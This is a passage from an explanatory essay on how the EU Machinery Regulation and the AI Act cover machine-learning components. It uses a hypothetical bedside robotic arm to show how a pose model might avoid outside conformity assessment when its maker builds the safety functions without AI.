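Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that this leaves a temporary gap, because the Machinery Regulation doesn't yet have equivalent duties in areas such as data governance and bias. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, says a transitional arrangement lets manufacturers rely on standards developed for the AI Act until there are specific ones for machinery. Until harmonised standards are available, manufacturers still have to assess the risks using current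 technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology.

Even the stricter assessment may not cover the model that causes the harm, because it applies only to machine learning that ensures a safety function. The bedside arm's maker could name the force cap and the emergency stop as its safety functions and build both without AI, which is good engineering. The pose model would then count as part of the arm's ordinary operation. The maker would still have to include it in the general risk assessment, but this high-risk category wouldn't require anyone outside the company to check how often the model gets the position of a bandaged elbow wrong.
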